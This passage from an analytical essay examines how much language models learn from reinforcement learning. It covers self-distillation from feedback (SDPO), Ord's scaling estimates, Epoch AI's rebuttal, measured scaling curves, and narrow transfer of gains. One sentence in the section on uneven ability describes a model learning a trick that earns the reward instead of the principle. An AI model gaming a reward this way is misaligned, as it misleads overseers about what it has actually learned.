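A failed program usually produces more information than the fact that it failed, such as a message that line 73 divided by zero and the input that caused the error. Training on outcomes reduces all of this to a reward of 0. At Ord's 3 bits per token, a 40-token message would carry 120 bits, although much of its wording is predictable.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, proposed a way to train on these messages, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The model writes an attempt and receives feedback. A copy of the model then rereads the attempt with the feedback in its prompt and acts as the teacher. Each possible token gets the advantage

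log(probability with the feedback / probability without it)

In one example, the model had to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With this feedback in its prompt, the teacher, a copy of the model, gave a lower probability to the code that included n and left the probabilities of most other tokens about the same. It found the mistake without seeing a correct solution, but SDPO can also show it one when another attempt at the same problem has succeeded.

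Hübotter and colleagues reported that Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy on LiveCodeBench programming problems with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. To separate the effect of the feedback from that of scoring every token, they averaged the token advantages within each attempt into a single number. SDPO still did better than GRPO, so the feedback helped even without a separate score for each token.

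Feedback can also help before the first success, when learning from outcomes stalls, as *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out. On very hard programming questions, Hübotter and colleagues trained a model on the error messages from its failed attempts, and it found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses a related method, in which the model reads a critique, writes a corrected attempt, and learns to produce such answers without the critique.

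All of these methods require a model that can understand the feedback. For example, SDPO did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The methods also train the model to match its better-informed copy, and *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) notes that this is only a substitute for maximising the reward.

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the substitute can fail badly. Hübotter and colleagues had trained and tested on the same programming problems, withholding only half of each problem's test cases from training. Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the training on half of the problems and tested the models on the other half. The table shows the change in accuracy on the unseen problems, in percentage points.

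| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

On problems from the training set, SDPO raised accuracy by 17 to 18 points even on unseen test cases, so the model had learned to solve those particular problems. The gains were also limited to the training material in science. Training Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions with SDPO raised its chemistry score to 77.7%, compared with 68.9% for GRPO. But SDPO lowered the model's average score in four other fields by 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by 1.6.

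Adhinarta and colleagues also found that, on Qwen3 models, SDPO's updates were less aligned with the policy gradient on unseen problems than GRPO's were, and often pointed away from it. A teacher that has seen the solution to one problem can push the student towards that solution without showing it how to find others. GRPO's single reward contains far less information, but in these tests it helped the model more on new problems.

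On-Policy Self-Distillation, a close relative of SDPO, shows the teacher a reference solution instead of feedback. Adhinarta and colleagues found that the solution hardly changed the teacher's probabilities. Most of the reported gain came from running the teacher in a mode with longer reasoning, which the student then copied. Robert and Qader (2026) report in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that the method uses a single attempt of at most 1,024 tokens, where GRPO uses eight of up to 16,000, but that each training step took about twice as long in a comparison at equal budgets. They identify the method's main danger as collapse, in which the model's range of reasoning narrows as it trains on its own judgements.

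When a program fails, the error message contains information about what went wrong, and a model can often use it to fix that program. Turning that information into an update that helps the model with the next program remains an open problem.

### Which methods count as reinforcement learning

In the cake analogy, prediction and reward are separate layers. The methods in this table combine them by giving the model a target to predict at each token or move as it learns from its own attempts.

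| Method | Source of the attempts | Target |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | The student | A teacher's probabilities |
| SDPO | The model | Its own probabilities after reading feedback |
| AlphaGo Zero | Games against itself | The probabilities from its search |

The formulas don't determine which layer these methods belong to. Hübotter and colleagues derive SDPO from a loss that compares two sets of next-token predictions, then prove that its gradient is a policy gradient with different advantages. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the teacher's scores a dense reward. LMSYS (2026) used reinforcement learning software to train a student model with no task reward, using only the difference between student and teacher as the signal. The student learned to reason more briefly without losing performance.

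The dispute about the cake is therefore partly about what "reinforcement learning" means. If it means only the "pure" kind that LeCun had in mind, his count of a few bits per attempt holds, and the extra bits in on-policy distillation or SDPO come from prediction, much as he recommended. But AlphaGo Zero's choice of moves then doesn't count as reinforcement learning, since the network learned it by imitation. If the term covers any system that improves through its own attempts, as Silver and Sutton's "experience" does, AlphaGo Zero is a prime example, and a few bits per attempt is no longer the limit.

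## What each view predicts about capability gains

LeCun's cake also implied that developers would start training with prediction and that reward would play a small part near the end. He was right about the order, since a language model starting from random parameters would almost never earn a reward, as Shen, Li and colleagues note in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). He deserves less credit for the type of data, because he illustrated prediction mainly with video, and it worked first with text.

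People can still dispute how small reinforcement learning's part would be, because "a cherry" could mean a share of the compute, of the information or of the final ability. Its share of the compute was small in early 2025 and has since grown considerably at some companies. There is no agreed way to measure its share of the final ability.

### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

Ord's forecast in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* is easier to test because it estimates how much compute further gains from reward training would take. Ord starts from two charts that OpenAI published in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Both charts plot accuracy on AIME against compute, on a logarithmic scale. One shows the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other shows the compute used for inference, which means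 running the finished model, here with longer reasoning. A later chart from the launch of o3 extends the training curve.

| Chart | Increase in compute | Accuracy | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 points |
| o1, reinforcement learning | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 points |
| o1 and o3, reinforcement learning | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 points |

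The training line is about half as steep as the inference line, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases for inference and about four for reward training, or a factor of 10,000. That factor is rounded, and the slopes in the table give about 4,300 and 7,400.

Ord also compared o1 with o3, which had about ten times as much reward training and reached the same scores with about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 likewise matched o3's scores with about a third as many tokens, which would fit another tenfold increase in reward training, though that increase was his guess.

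To compare reward training with pretraining, he used two earlier estimates that 100 times more training compute gives the same improvement as 1,000 times more inference. One of these estimates came from experiments with board games. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. If reward training needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, an equal step would take a million times more reward training. That figure depends on two rough conversions, and an error in either would change it by a large factor.

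Even with returns this poor, scaling up reward training was worthwhile at first because it used so little compute. A tenfold increase from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute raises total compute by only about 9%. Once reward training uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. In October 2025, Ord wrote in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the web version of the paper, that he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before further scaling required large increases in total compute. By November he allowed for "another jump or two".

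### A shifted curve and a flatter one

Ord wrote that this poor scaling fits with how little information a reward carries. A reader objected that a constant inefficiency can't flatten a curve. Suppose a model's score rises with pretraining compute C as

score = a + b · log10(C)

where b is the gain per tenfold increase. If reward training always needs K times as much compute for the same score, its curve is

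score = a + b · log10(C/K) = a + b · log10(C) − b · log10(K)

The line drops by a fixed amount, and its slope, b, stays the same. If K were 10,000, reward training would start four tenfold steps behind and then improve just as fast. The line would be flatter only if the inefficiency grew during training.

Longer rollouts can cause such growth. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers lengthened from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 training steps, roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If length grows in proportion, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. Using 100 times more compute then allows only ten times more steps, which would halve the slope. Ord's figures imply a slope one-third as steep as pretraining's, so longer rollouts could explain much of the difference, but not all. Ord agreed that a low number of bits doesn't by itself explain the shape of his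 results.

The objection also suggests controlling the length as a remedy. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a penalty on thinking time during reinforcement learning. On tests such as AIME, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further as its answers lengthened again. Inefficiency due to length therefore depends partly on the developer's choices.

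### Epoch AI's reply

*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, accepts that reward training helps largely by making longer answers useful. It disputes the 10,000 figure and the idea that high inference costs will last.

The 10,000 figure comes from a few points on charts whose axes originally had no numbers. A later version of the o1 chart has relative numbers and confirms the hundredfold range but adds no data. The slope also depends on the training method. Epoch AI points to a graph in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), where a newer method, ScaleRL, improves more than twice as steeply as GRPO. Those runs used much less compute than o1 or o3, so the comparison is only an illustration. Still, if reward training gained twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as Ord estimated,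 his 10,000 would fall to 100 and his million to 1,000.

Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. For example, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the price fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold per year. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models and that the decline may slow.

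Falling prices are a stronger reason to doubt that costs will stay high than to doubt Ord's forecast about progress. A task that costs $50,000 the first time a model completes it may cost $5,000 a year later, but whoever wants the next new ability first still has to pay the high initial price.

### Measured scaling curves

Since Ord had to read slopes from company charts, controlled experiments are a better test. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study how reward training improves with compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate on maths problems that they had held out of training:

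R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B controls how sharply the curve rises. If B is 1, ten times C_mid gives 91% of the possible gain and 100 times gives 99%. The middle of such a curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and Ord presumes that OpenAI's charts show this part.

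For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of training closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. The gains from reward training can therefore be predictable, at least on new problems of the same kind. But methods that did better early in training sometimes levelled off at lower performance. Training with rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens improved the model more slowly at first than training with rollouts of up to 14,000, but later gave better results. Choosing a method by its early rate of improvement can therefore mean choosing the wrong one.

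In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues also raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% by calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers, though this change made little difference once they had adopted their other improvements. A larger model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance using one-sixth as much compute for reward training. Counting bits would have predicted none of these differences, because the checker's verdict carried at most one bit per attempt in all of these runs.

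Their curves hold the pretrained model fixed. Shen and colleagues varied both stages, using chess to keep the cost down. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. A puzzle earned 1 only if every move was right. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reward training, the results fitted

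score = f(L) + g · (log10 C − log10 C_ref)

where L is the pretraining loss, C is the compute used for reward training and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. A lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after reward training, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. The gain per tenfold increase, g, was larger for models that had seen more games. Pretraining thus raised both the level the models reached and the speed at which they learned from reward.

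The researchers used these curves to estimate the best way to divide a computing budget between pretraining and reward training. Reward training's best share rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model, each at the budget where that size first became the best choice. Pretraining still took most of the budget, but reward training's share was larger than the "cherry on the cake" comparison suggests. These shares apply to accuracy in a single attempt. For solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, extra pretraining often helped more.

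The chess models had a vocabulary of only 81 tokens, and their pretraining used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute that leading language models need. Shen and colleagues found the same two effects of pretraining in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on maths text, but they estimated the best split from chess alone.

Two other papers also cast doubt on a single exchange rate. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that returns depend on total compute and on how the base model and the set of problems interact. The best number of attempts per problem grows with the compute budget, then levels off at a point that differs between models and datasets. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived both S-shaped and straight-line scaling from a mathematical model of how reward changes a language model's choice of strategy. When they used such curves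 to predict later stages of training, accuracy varied with the training data and the subject.

Meta reports that Muse Spark's gains form a straight line when plotted against training steps on a logarithmic scale. Ord was right that each further gain requires a multiple of the training needed for the last one, but the measured runs do not support 10,000 as a general constant.

### How much compute developers spend on reward

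Developers rarely disclose how they divide their compute, and the available figures measure different things. DeepSeek used 100,000 processor hours for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the pretraining compute. In January 2025, according to the newsletter Signal to Noise, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that spending on the reinforcement learning stage was "small for all players". Industry analysts at SemiAnalysis still called it generally small that June in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*.

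A month later, at the launch of Grok 4, xAI showed a chart suggesting that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pretraining. In November 2025, Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point.

The evidence for 2026 is weaker. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an agency's blog post, reports that the programming tool company Cursor disclosed using more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model. The post concludes that leading laboratories in general now use more compute after pretraining than during it, but one company's disclosure can't establish that. The newsletter Signal to Noise put post-training's share of training compute at 80% in early 2026. That figure isn't a developer's disclosure, and post-training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement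 learning.

Even an accurate figure for reward training's share of compute would not show how much a model learned from reward. If a developer doubles the length of every rollout, reward training uses at least twice the compute, but each verdict still carries at most one bit. The share also depends on the unit of compute. Generating rollouts is slow, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* notes, so reward training takes up a larger share of processor hours than of arithmetic operations.

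A stage's share of compute also doesn't measure how much the stage helped, because the first units of compute may have added far more than the last. Developers may spend heavily on reward for a task such as operating a company's software simply because little text shows how to do it. The final training run is also only part of the effort. Epoch AI's analysis of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai separates the cost of final training runs from total spending on compute for research and development. Failed experiments with rewards would count only in the total.

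### Narrower gains and uneven ability

In the essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord proposed that because rewards contain few bits, they would limit the breadth of what models learn but not the depth. DeepMind's reward-trained systems became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no developer has in mind, and early GPT models surprised their makers with new abilities. Ord expected reward training to produce far fewer such surprises.

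Dwarkesh Patel's account also implies uneven ability. Gains should cluster in areas where the model already succeeds some of the time and there is a way to check its answers, because a reward is informative only there. A reader commenting on Patel's site describes another cause: a model with a vague grasp of a subject may learn a trick that earns the reward instead of the general principle, because the trick is easier to find.

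In a recent test, Cheng and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both models improved at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not improve its performance on every task.

Some of the transfer was substantial. On a task called BoxNet, which the maths training did not cover, Qwen's single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Gemma also solved more BoxNet problems in 1,024 attempts, but its single-attempt accuracy fell.

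These results support Ord and Patel's view that gains are reliable in the trained subject and erratic elsewhere, but they count against Ord's explanation for it. Cheng and colleagues also trained both models by supervised fine-tuning on 40,000 maths solutions from a larger Qwen model. Even at an average of only 1,000 tokens each, these solutions would have carried about 120 million bits at Ord's rate. Each reinforcement learning run contained about 1.6 million attempts, so its rewards carried at most 1.6 million bits. Yet fine-tuning made Gemma worse on every task outside maths, and Qwen worse on many of them.

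Training on more bits about maths did not make the models more broadly capable. The range of the training data and how well it suits the model seem to matter more. The solutions came from a model related to Qwen, which probably explains why fine-tuning harmed Gemma more widely. Adhinarta and colleagues found a similar pattern in their chemistry experiment, where GRPO slightly improved the model in four other sciences, while training on much denser feedback made it considerably worse.

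Reports from industry are mixed. Meta says that Muse Spark's gains from reward carried over smoothly to tasks it had not seen in training, though those tasks may still belong to familiar subjects. Big Technology, a newsletter, reports that reinforcement learning tends not to generalise well, and expects models to differ more as companies train them on different activities. SemiAnalysis describes an unplanned ability in o3, which could work out where a photo was taken although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to. Ord made his forecast after that example, so the example doesn't test it.

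Surprises are hard to count because outsiders don't know which tasks a company trained on, so they can't tell whether a new ability came from transfer or from an undisclosed training set. Developers could also train on a wider range of tasks. A reward carries few bits per attempt in any subject, but thousands of different tasks with reliable checkers would spread those bits over much more of what people want from a model.

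### What caused the speed-up since 2024

Supporters of reinforcement learning can point to faster progress since companies adopted it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the speed-up to April 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the pace at about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 after it, but describes the data from before 2023 as very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures and tentatively attributes it to reasoning models.

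The estimated change came five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A second series, METR's time horizon, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Epoch AI dates the speed-up in this series to October 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates it to February or March, and notes that several models without built-in reasoning also lie on the faster trend. These dates come from fitting two straight lines to a small number of models, so a difference of a few months can't rule out any cause.

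In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best index score among reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since the first of them appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models. But reward training isn't the only difference between the two groups. Companies may also put their best base models and data into reasoning models, which write much longer answers.

Much of a capability gain can come from longer answers. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. When their answers were the same length, Sonnet 3.7 was only somewhat better. Most of its advantage came from writing answers about 30 times longer. But Sonnet 3.6 could not use that much extra text productively, so the gain from longer answers was partly due to training.

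OpenAI may have come close to holding the base model fixed. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o, and 18 months of improvement came from post-training and reinforcement learning alone. This is an analysts' claim, not a disclosure by OpenAI. If it is right, better pretraining can't explain those gains, but new fine-tuning data and longer inference still could. Meta, by contrast, changed its pretraining method and expanded reinforcement learning in the same model. It says the new pretraining method reaches a given level of ability with less than a tenth of the compute that Llama 4 Maverick needed.

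An experiment could separate these causes by training an older and a newer base model, each with and without rewards, then testing all four versions with the same number of tokens per answer. The scores below are invented.

| Base model | Without reward training | With reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 20 | 35 |
| Newer | 30 | 60 |

The total gain is 40 points. Reward training adds 15 points to the older model and 30 to the newer one, so its share of the total is 38% if the developer adds it before improving the base and 75% if afterwards. The 15-point difference is an interaction between reward training and the better base, and arithmetic can't assign it to either one. Real training very likely has such an interaction, because Shen and colleagues found that models with more pretraining improved faster under reward.

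A full test would repeat the comparison at several answer lengths and include subjects outside the training data. To separate what the model learns from the verdicts from the effects of extra training, it would also need two more versions of each base model, one given supervised fine-tuning with the same compute and one trained with random rewards. Shen and colleagues' chess experiment comes closest, at a tiny fraction of the scale. Large developers already have the saved models needed to attempt the full test.

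The table compares the main forecasts with the evidence up to late 2026. Denser signals, such as a teacher's scores or error messages, would weaken any forecast that assumes one bit of information per attempt.

| View | Prediction | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun's cake | Prediction comes first and reward late | Correct for language models |
| LeCun's cake | Reward is a small part | 3.75% of pretraining compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, about equal for Grok 4; the share of ability is unknown |
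| Ord on scaling | Reward training needs 10,000 times more compute to match 100 times more inference | Returns do diminish, but Khatri and colleagues found that the curve depends on the method and the model |
| Ord on scaling | Cheap gains end after another jump or two | Undecided; Epoch AI still measured steady progress in September 2026, from all causes together |
| Ord on breadth | Gains are deep but narrow | Partly correct; Cheng and colleagues found erratic transfer, but supervised fine-tuning did more damage outside maths |
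| Patel on the pass rate | Reward teaches little until the model sometimes succeeds | Supported; Shen and colleagues saw limited gains from weakly pretrained models |
| A bit of reward is worth more than a bit of text | A few bits produce large gains in a well-prepared model | Supported in trained subjects; the value depends heavily on pretraining |
| Silver and Sutton | Agents will learn mostly from experience | Undecided; spending on reward has grown, but language models still start from human text |
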